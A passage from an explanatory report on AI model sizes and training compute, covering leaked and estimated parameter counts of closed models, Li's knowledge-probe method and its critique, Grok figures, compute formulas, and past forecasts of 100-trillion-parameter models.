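DeepSeek therefore served V3 on far more GPUs than it needed to store the model. The smallest unit for processing prompts had 32 GPUs, and the smallest for generating answers had 320. Each GPU in the larger unit held one expert per layer, and 64 of them held the shared expert and extra copies of heavily used experts. DeepSeek regularly changed which experts it copied, for example every ten minutes, as demand shifted.

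Kimi recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast connections for K3, although one server can hold the weights. The routed experts take up about 170 GB per GPU when spread over eight GPUs but only about 43 GB when spread over 32, which leaves much more memory for the stored context of users' conversations.

Sparse models lose most of their advantage on a home computer. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 336 GB and fits in a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 do not fit. A dense model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would need only 52 GB. K3's experts could be kept on a solid-state drive, but each token uses about 24 GB of expert weights, and reading them at 7 GB a second would take about three and a half seconds per token unless some were already in memory.

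## How large the undisclosed models are

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and most leading closed models since then have no published size either. Outsiders estimate sizes from leaks, how fast and cheaply a model runs, how many obscure facts it can reproduce, and remarks by developers, chiefly Elon Musk. The largest closed models of mid-2026 probably had a few trillion total parameters, but estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of six.

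### The source of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion

On 20 June 2023, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software project PyTorch, replying that he "might have heard the same". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *gpt 4s secret has been revealed*, Microsoft's head of AI for Bing had hinted at it the day before.

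Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis published a longer account by Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and uses two of them at a time. The two accounts agree on the total but not on the number of experts. Two experts of 111 billion parameters add up to 222 billion, so Hotz may have had a garbled version of the same information.

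In March 2024, AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) said only that the 1.8-trillion-parameter model might be GPT-4, because Nvidia called it "GPT-MoE", which many people took to mean GPT-4. Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, so Huang may have known the real size, but the number had already been public for eight months. Several well-placed people have repeated or supported the number, but they may all have got it from the same source, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

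### Size from speed and price

Erdil estimated the sizes of two later models from what customers could see in late 2024:

| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

For GPT-4o, he worked in three steps:

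1. He calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could run GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 GPUs, at $3 per GPU-hour. A provider can give each user more speed by serving fewer users at once, but each token then costs more.
2. He repeated the calculation for scaled-down copies of GPT-4.
3. He looked for the copy that could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second at OpenAI's price and still leave a profit. It was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

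An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to about 200 billion. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, so the range is roughly 100 to 400 billion.

Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. A very efficient provider might have broken even serving a model as large as GPT-4 at Anthropic's speed and price. Erdil chose a much lower number because he assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, and because the model hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context.

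Both estimates depend on the GPT-4 leak, since Erdil scaled down from GPT-4's leaked size. They also assume that the newer models use about the same share of their parameters per token as GPT-4. Speed depends mostly on the number of parameters used per token. An eighth-size GPT-4 would use about 28 billion expert parameters per token. DeepSeek-V3, released in the same month as Erdil's analysis, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. If GPT-4o was as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, it could have had several times 200 billion parameters and still run at the speed Erdil observed.

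### Size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's total parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. Better training can improve reasoning without making a model larger, but a model can't deduce the year a small-town museum opened, so it has to memorize the year. Even if it can narrow the year down to 500 possibilities, storing the right one takes about nine bits. Earlier research suggests that models can store two to four bits per parameter.

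The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Li sorted them with six models of increasing ability, from the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. The question about Norway's capital is in the first tier, the one about the founding year of Eliot, Maine, is in the fifth, and the one about which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada) is in the seventh.

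In the July 2026 revision of the paper, Li fitted the scores of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, to a straight line:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

A is the average score across the tiers, and N is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, so log₁₀(N) is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or 3.67, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score 0.05 higher roughly doubles the estimate.

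To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models and a factor of three for 86 percent. The 90 percent interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Above about a trillion parameters, the line is fitted to very few models, and Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, is not among them.

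Ordinary benchmarks are much less suitable for estimating a model's size. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose by about two percentage points a month. Scores on Li's test rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

Among the 41 sparse models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.67) and active parameters for 41 percent. This fits the idea that a model stores facts across all its experts, but the gap probably overstates the difference between the two measures. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) points out that the active counts of the sparse models in the paper's original April version fell mostly between 10 and 40 billion. Such a narrow range lowers R². The typical error in predicted size was a factor of 1.69 with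 active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters, a difference of only about 13 percent.

### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

The April version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found two main problems with it. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer but raised any negative tier score to zero, which did not match the paper's description. This raised small models' scores most, because they give more wrong answers. With small models scoring closer to large ones, each extra point implied a larger increase in size, which inflated the estimates for the largest models. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

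Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC presented this figure as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, not as the model's true size. Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, and that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He listed alternative ways of scoring and fitting, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

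For the July revision, Li removed 89 faulty questions and stopped penalising wrong answers. The table gives the higher-scoring version of each model, with sizes in trillions of parameters:

| Model | April | Sturb and LawrenceC | July | July 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 3.0 | 0.9 to 9.6 |
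| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 2.2 |

The revision removed the inconsistency, but the estimate still depends heavily on how answers are scored. With the cleaned questions, a full penalty for wrong answers and no minimum score, Li still gets 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, compared with 4.7 trillion with no penalty. He prefers no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust. That is a reasonable rule, but it isn't evidence that 4.7 trillion is closer to the truth.

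### When the probes fail

The errors can be much larger than a factor of three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the July formula gives 181 billion when the model answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion, the formula gives 1.5 trillion. Li left some open models out of the calibration because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their recall. Closed models may have the same problems, and outsiders can't easily correct for them.

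Refusals are scored as wrong answers, and they affect the estimates most for Anthropic's models. Based on direct answers, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the fall to later models declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates for those models as lower bounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model that can answer with or without reasoning, but the same formula gives an estimate of about 1.1 trillion parameters without reasoning and 225 billion with it.

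SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If so, all of these models should contain roughly the same factual knowledge, but their scores correspond to about 390 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 1.3 trillion for o1 and 2.1 trillion for o3. Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, far less than the 11.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Either the report is wrong, or further training of the same base model can change its estimated size about fivefold.

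Li also compared the wrong answers that models gave to obscure questions. Versions of the same model often make the same mistake, while separately trained models rarely do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time when both were wrong. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was below 10 percent, which suggests new training runs or heavily changed base models. These comparisons use only 11 to 48 questions each, so they are weak evidence against the SemiAnalysis report.

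### Musk's figures for Grok

Unlike most heads of leading AI companies, Musk has stated the sizes of closed models. In November 2025 he said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), this is double the size of the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would put that model at 3 trillion. In April 2026 Musk said the company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

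The models in use in 2026 were smaller. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that Grok V9-Medium finished training in early June with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times the roughly 500 billion of the production model, v8-small. Musk has given the same 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5, which his company, now called SpaceXAI, launched on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He has put Grok 4.6 at 2 trillion.

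Musk is in a position to know these numbers, but he has an interest in making his models sound large, and outsiders can't check the numbers without the weights. The figures of 6 and 10 trillion describe models in training. 凤凰网 reported in early December 2026 that Grok 5 was still unreleased and the company had not published the model's final total or active parameter count.

Li's estimates give some independent support. His July formula gives 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. These are about a third below the 3 trillion that Musk's comparison implies, but well within the interval. The estimate of 0.7 trillion for Grok 4.20 would also fit a model of about 500 billion parameters, although Grok 4.20 and v8-small may not be the same model.

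### Did closed models shrink and then grow?

OpenAI's models offer the longest series. In this table, the probe estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from putting their scores into Li's July formula:

| Model | Year | Leak, or speed and price | Knowledge probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.2 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | – | 2.2 trillion |
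| GPT-5 | 2025 | – | 2.0 trillion |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | – | 0.6 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | – | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | – | 4.7 trillion |

Both methods suggest that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, but Erdil estimated an eightfold reduction, while the probes give a factor of only 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Both estimates could be right if OpenAI made GPT-4o sparser, cutting active parameters much more than total parameters. GPT-4o's lower price and higher speed are good evidence that it needed less computation per token. More computation per token makes a model slower and more expensive to run, which is also why developers limited the size of dense models. The estimate that total parameters fell from 1.8 trillion to 200 billion depends on the leak.

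The evidence for later growth is better. Under the July scoring, the 90 percent interval for GPT-4o ends at about 1.2 trillion parameters, and the interval for GPT-5.5 starts at 1.5 trillion. Erdil had expected the generation after GPT-4o to match or slightly exceed GPT-4 in size, and the estimates of about 2 trillion for GPT-5 fit that. But GPT-5.1 scored much lower than GPT-5, possibly because it is smaller or refuses more often. GPT-4.1 almost never refuses, so lucky guesses may have raised its score.

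Models also shrank at different times at different companies. If Musk's numbers are right, his company's main model shrank after 2024, from about 3 trillion parameters in 2025 to about 500 billion by the first half of 2026, and then grew to 1.5 trillion that summer.

Li's estimates and Musk's statements refer to total parameters. Closed models could therefore have grown severalfold since 2024 without using much more computation per token, as the largest open models did between Grok-1 and Kimi K3.

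## How parameter growth and data growth combine into compute growth

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens seen. If N triples and D doubles, compute grows sixfold. Annual growth rates multiply in the same way. If a developer's N grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and D by a factor of 3, its training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year. When the rates are expressed in orders of magnitude (OOM), they are added instead, so 0.18 + 0.48 gives about 0.65 OOM a year.

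### From one model to the next

| Step | Compute | Active parameters | Tokens seen | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to PaLM | 8.0 times | 3.1 times | 2.6 times | 2.8 times each |
| PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B | 15 times | 0.75 times | 20 times | 3.9 times each |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.95 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times each |

The last column is the square root of compute growth. It shows the factor by which parameters and tokens would each have grown if developers had divided the increase equally between them, as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

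From GPT-3 to PaLM, parameters rose from 175 to 540 billion and tokens from 300 to 780 billion. Parameters contributed 0.49 orders of magnitude to the growth in training compute and tokens 0.41, for a total of 0.90, so parameters account for slightly more than half. Under the 2020 scaling law, the same growth in compute would have meant 4.6 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. The actual split was nearly equal, but PaLM still had too few tokens because GPT-3 had only 1.7 per parameter.

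Splitting compute growth equally between parameters and data makes sense only if the starting model is already well balanced. If Meta had multiplied both PaLM's parameters and its training tokens by 3.9, it would have trained a 2.1-trillion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, keeping PaLM's ratio of 1.4 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B would train a 563-billion-parameter model on 11.3 trillion tokens, which is 1.04 times PaLM's size and 14 times its data. Most of the shift from PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B therefore corrected PaLM's imbalance. Meta went somewhat further in the same direction because its own scaling law favoured a smaller model and more text.

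On a logarithmic scale, the increase in training tokens accounts for about three quarters of DeepSeek's compute growth. Its total parameter count grew by a factor of 2.4, but using that number in the formula would give a 5.3-fold increase in compute instead of a 2.95-fold one.

A model trained on more data can still need less compute if it has fewer active parameters. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, 1.4 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the newer model has 16 billion active parameters, about a third of V4-Pro's. By the formula, its pre-training took 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 45 percent of the compute used for V4-Pro.

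### Comparing the measured growth rates

Epoch AI has measured compute growth for several groups of models:

| Models | Period | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to 2025 | 4.4 times |
| Ten largest models of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times |
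| Leading language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5 times |

The 4.4-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. For language datasets, Epoch AI gives growth of 3.7 times a year and Our World in Data gives 3 times, although small academic datasets from the early years inflate both rates.

If these rates described the same models, dividing compute growth by data growth would give the growth in active parameters. If compute grows 5 times a year and data grows 3.7 times, active parameters grow 1.35 times a year, doubling every 28 months. If data grows only 3 times a year, parameters grow 1.67 times. With compute growth of 4.4 times a year, the same two data rates give parameter growth of 1.2 and 1.5 times. All of these are well below the 2.2 times a year needed for parameters and data to contribute equally to fivefold compute growth.

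Published model sizes have grown more slowly than even the low estimate of 1.35 times a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, models would have reached about a trillion active parameters by mid-2026. Kimi K3, the largest open model, has 104 billion active parameters.

One reason is that the rates cover different models. The fivefold rate describes the largest language models, while the data rates also cover many small ones. Compute for notable language models as a whole grew faster, at 9.5 times a year. Epoch AI suggests that these models started from a low base and that their growth slowed after they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. Dividing 9.5 by 3.7 gives parameter growth of 2.6 times a year, about twice the earlier result, but the 9.5 and 3.7 rates cover different periods.

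Estimates of compute growth among top models also depend on whether the models are chosen by compute or by performance. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have led to 56 times as much. The models with the most compute in that period were often not the best performers.

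Another problem is that dataset size is not the same as tokens seen during training. Epoch AI puts BERT-Large's training compute at 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With 340 million parameters, this implies 137 billion tokens seen, or about 31 passes through a 4.4-billion-token dataset. Between BERT-Large and Llama 3.1 405B, the dataset grew about 3,500-fold, but tokens seen grew only 114-fold and compute grew about 136,000-fold. Dividing compute growth by dataset growth would suggest that the parameter count grew 38-fold, when it grew almost 1,200-fold.

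The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI lists PaLM's dataset as 1.6 times the size of GPT-3's, but the amount of data used in training grew by more than that, because GPT-3 was not trained on its whole dataset. Dividing the eightfold growth in compute by 1.6 gives PaLM about five times as many parameters as GPT-3, when it has only 3.1 times as many.

Small uncertainties in the rates also compound into large ones over several years. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for compute growth in leading language models. With data growing 3 to 3.7 times a year, parameter counts could be growing anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0 times a year. Over six years, they would increase between 1.6-fold and 64-fold.

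The division does work when all three quantities come from the same models. The logarithm of compute is then the sum of the logarithms of N and D, plus a constant. If all three logarithms are fitted against the same dates by ordinary least squares, the slopes for N and D add up exactly to the slope for compute. Growth rates between two models combine in the same way. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, active parameters grew 1.2 times a year and tokens seen 2.6 times, which multiply to compute growth of 3.2 times a year. This is below Epoch AI's fivefold rate partly because GPT-3 was far ahead in 2020, with nearly three times the compute of the next largest language model in Epoch AI's table.

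Researchers can't make this comparison for most leading models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it had calculated the compute of only seven from parameter counts and dataset sizes. For the others, it relied on hardware, costs, developers' statements or benchmark scores, or gave no number. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

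The calculation is circular for the seven models. Epoch AI obtained Llama 3.1 405B's compute by multiplying its parameters and tokens, so agreement is expected. DeepSeek-V3 allows a better test because DeepSeek reported its training GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses scaling formulas to predict that training would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

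### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run it knows of. If all of this compute had gone into one pre-training run on 45 trillion tokens, the most any developer has reported, the model would need 1.9 trillion active parameters. Musk's remarks imply that it has about 3 trillion total parameters. If it were as sparse as Kimi K3, about 110 billion of those would be active, and the same compute would be enough to pre-train it on 750 trillion tokens. Grok 4 must therefore be much less sparse than recent open models, have been trained on far more tokens than any developer has reported, or have used a large part of its compute outside pre-training.

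The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N operations for each token in the model's attempts at tasks: 2N to write it and 6N to learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N, because its method also runs each attempt through a reference model, at a further 2N. A token in reinforcement learning therefore takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a token in pre-training. The total is still proportional to N, so the formula can be extended. With R for the tokens in the attempts and the higher of the two costs:

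C ≈ 6N × (D + 1.67R)

Developers rarely publish R, but some publish the chip time they used. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give enough detail to estimate the share for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Stage | GPUs and days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 40,704 |
| Further training on selected data | 1,024 for about 1.5 days | 1,536 |
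| Training on long documents | 1,024 for about 1 day | 1,024 |
| Extended reinforcement learning | 224 for 21 days | 4,704 |

The last stage took about 10 percent of these GPU-days. The table leaves out fine-tuning and an earlier five days of reinforcement learning, for which Ettinger and colleagues do not give the number of GPUs.

Reinforcement learning's share of arithmetic is smaller, because generating the attempts uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. On that assumption, the extended run took 2 to 8 × 10²² FLOP. The first three stages took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so reinforcement learning was about 2 to 7 percent of the total.

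DeepSeek's use of compute for post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, has grown quickly. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 5,000 GPU-hours for everything after pre-training and context extension, or 0.2 percent of the total. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training. If this refers to the 2.66 million GPU-hours DeepSeek spent on pre-training V3, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times the earlier figure. The 5,000 GPU-hours exclude the training of DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into V3.

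The share may be much higher elsewhere. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. This is a second-hand report from a marketing agency's blog.

Epoch AI says that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. It cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would rise from 1 percent of pre-training compute to the same level in eight months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the developer's whole training budget.

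### Other compute that 6ND misses

Developers do some of the reinforcement learning on models that users never see. To make V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then used their answers as training data for the final model. For V4, it also trained specialists, but had the final model write its own answers and learn from the probabilities the specialists assigned to them. Multiplying the final model's parameter count by the number of tokens it was trained on therefore leaves out the compute used to train the specialists.

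A similar question arises when one company builds on another's model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. Moonshot had already used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train the base model. An estimate of the compute needed to produce Composer 2 should include that amount, but an industry total that already counts it under Kimi K2.5 should not add it again.

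Synthetic data takes compute to generate as well as to train on. In the K2-Horizon corpus, 800 billion tokens of solutions to mathematics problems were generated with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. At two operations per parameter per token, this took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a third as much as training a model of the same size on the text. If the generating model has three times as many active parameters as the model being trained, generating the text takes as much compute as training on it. Generation takes ten times as much compute if the developer keeps only one attempt in ten. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data.

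Repeated text counts towards D on every pass, so compute can grow without any new text. For example, one set of experiments in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* compares one, two and four passes through the same data before reinforcement learning. Repetition can also be hard to see in published totals. Ettinger and colleagues assembled a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, repeating some of the better documents. Training their 32-billion-parameter model took slightly less than one pass through this mix but still repeated some documents.

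6ND also leaves out the extra attention arithmetic for long contexts. After pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek spent 119,000 GPU-hours extending the model's context to 128,000 tokens. At V3's pre-training speed, that would have been enough time to train on another 660 billion tokens.

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained the model on another 944 billion tokens, in passages of 128,000 tokens, to introduce a form of attention that needs less computation. Each token now attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. The model still scores every earlier token to make the selection, but scoring takes much less computation than attending. In V4.1-Flash, lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

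### Why compute grew

The formula splits compute growth into parameter growth and data growth, but it doesn't explain why developers used more compute. They usually set a compute budget first, then choose the number of parameters and tokens to fit it. Meta's budget for Llama 3.1 405B was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it spent on a model with a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If Meta had kept PaLM's 540 billion parameters, it would have cut the training data to 11.7 trillion tokens to stay within the same budget, rather than using a third more compute.

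Compute growth can also be broken down by hardware and training time. Epoch AI finds that larger clusters have probably been the most important factor since 2018, followed by longer training runs and better hardware. It estimates that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Spending is closer to a cause of compute growth, because a company must decide to spend the money, but it does not explain why the company expected it to pay off.

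Training compute can fall from one model to the next even when the developer has not run short of chips or text. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The likely reason is that OpenAI chose to apply new reasoning methods to a smaller model.

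## Forecasts of trillion- and hundred-trillion-parameter models

In 2021, the heads of two chip companies forecast AI models with 100 trillion parameters, and one of the two expected them by 2023. By early December 2026, no developer had announced a trained model of that size, and the largest open model, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters. Forecasters who expected growth to slow were more accurate, although some of their predictions cannot be scored because developers keep the sizes of closed models secret.

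Whether a forecast came true can also depend on what counts as a model of that size. A company may build one that is not a leading general model, and a sparse model may use only a few percent of its parameters on each token. The table gives the first known case of each kind:

| Size | Any trained model, by total parameters | Leading general model, by total parameters | Dense model, or active parameters |
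|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | Switch, January 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023, if the leak is right | Tele-FLM-1T, 2024, after a brief run at full size |
| 10 trillion | M6-10T, October 2021 | None known | None known |
| 100 trillion | None known, only the capacity tests Persia and BaGuaLu | None known | None known |

### Nvidia's forecast for 2023

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a keynote speech on 12 April 2021 that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months (transcript by Rev, 2021). He expected models with several trillion parameters by the following year and "100 trillion plus parameter models by 2023".

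The forecast extended a trend through seven language models. Nvidia's accompanying slide runs from ELMo (February 2018, 94 million parameters) to GPT-3 (May 2020), with axes that continue to 2023 and 1,000 trillion parameters. Model size grew about 1,900-fold in the 27 months between ELMo and GPT-3, doubling every two and a half months. At that rate, models would have reached 100 trillion parameters by April 2022, so Huang's date allowed for some slowing. *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*, an undated Nvidia article, gives a shorter doubling time of two months.

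Huang's forecast of models with several trillion parameters was correct if sparse and recommendation models count. Alibaba trained M6-10T within six months of the speech, and Meta described its 12-trillion-parameter recommendation model the same year. But all seven models on the slide were dense apart from their embedding tables, and the largest dense language model of 2022 was PaLM, with 0.54 trillion parameters. The 100-trillion forecast came true only in the sense that two teams showed their hardware could hold that many parameters.

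A training time that Huang gave in the same speech should have raised doubts. He said that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer, which he described as the fifth fastest in the world. A dense model 100 times larger, trained on the same amount of text, would take 25 to 33 years on Selene. Huang concluded that the world would need many more of Nvidia's systems.

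### The rumour about GPT-4

The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters goes back at least to Andrew Feldman, the head of the chipmaker Cerebras. In August 2021, Cerebras announced hardware for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. WIRED's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* quotes Feldman as saying, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years.

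Feldman's information was second-hand, and he was selling hardware for models of that size. He did have a connection to OpenAI, since Sam Altman had invested in Cerebras. Feldman also acknowledged that Cerebras had only filled its system with synthetic parameters and had not trained a model, because no model of that size existed.

Altman contradicted him within weeks, at an online meeting with about 250 people, mostly from the discussion site LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI* relies on an attendee's notes, which the attendee later took offline at Altman's request. According to the notes, Altman said GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. He expected most of the improvement to come from better data and algorithms and more precise fine-tuning. He said OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters, and he thought a model that large was a long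 way off.

The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters spread anyway. Towards Data Science published an article with the claim in its headline on 11 September 2021, and a blog reposted it more than a year later as *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022). A chart showing a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 also circulated on social media for months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, in January 2023 Altman called it "complete bullshit" and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody. Tech Monitor quotes Altman as saying he had no idea where the rumours came from.

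If the leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, Feldman's number was about 55 times the true figure. Altman was right to reject it, but his own forecast is harder to judge. By the leak, GPT-4 has ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but the two experts it uses at a time have a combined 222 billion, only about a quarter more than GPT-3.

### The comparison with the brain

The number 100 trillion was attractive partly because it is close to common estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain. Cerebras (2021) said the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and called its system the first "brain-scale" AI solution. Huang gave 125 trillion but described the comparison as very loose.

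The British chip company Graphcore planned for even larger models. Toon and Knowles (2022), in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, promised a machine by 2024 that would exceed the brain's "parametric capacity" and support models with 500 trillion parameters. It would cost about $120 million. They named it the Good computer after Jack Good, who wrote about ultra-intelligent machines in 1965. AIwire (2022) reports that Knowles put the largest neural networks of the time at around a trillion parameters, two or three orders of magnitude short of the brain.

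Comparing parameters to synapses gives no reason to expect a model to change in any particular way when it reaches 100 trillion parameters. A synapse resembles a weight in a neural network because one neuron affects another through it, but a synapse is a living structure whose behaviour depends on timing and chemistry, while a parameter is a single stored number. A network can also use the same weight in many places, as convolutional image models do, while a brain would need separate synapses. The Persia test also showed that a model can have many parameters without much ability.

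Holding a model in memory is also much easier than training it. Toon and Knowles planned a machine with up to 4 petabytes of memory, which would provide 8 bytes for each of 500 trillion parameters, half of what training usually needs. The machine was to perform over 10¹⁹ operations a second. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, training a dense model of that size would take nearly three years on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, and about 95,000 years on 20 tokens per parameter. No developer has announced a 500-trillion-parameter model.

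### What the extrapolations ignored

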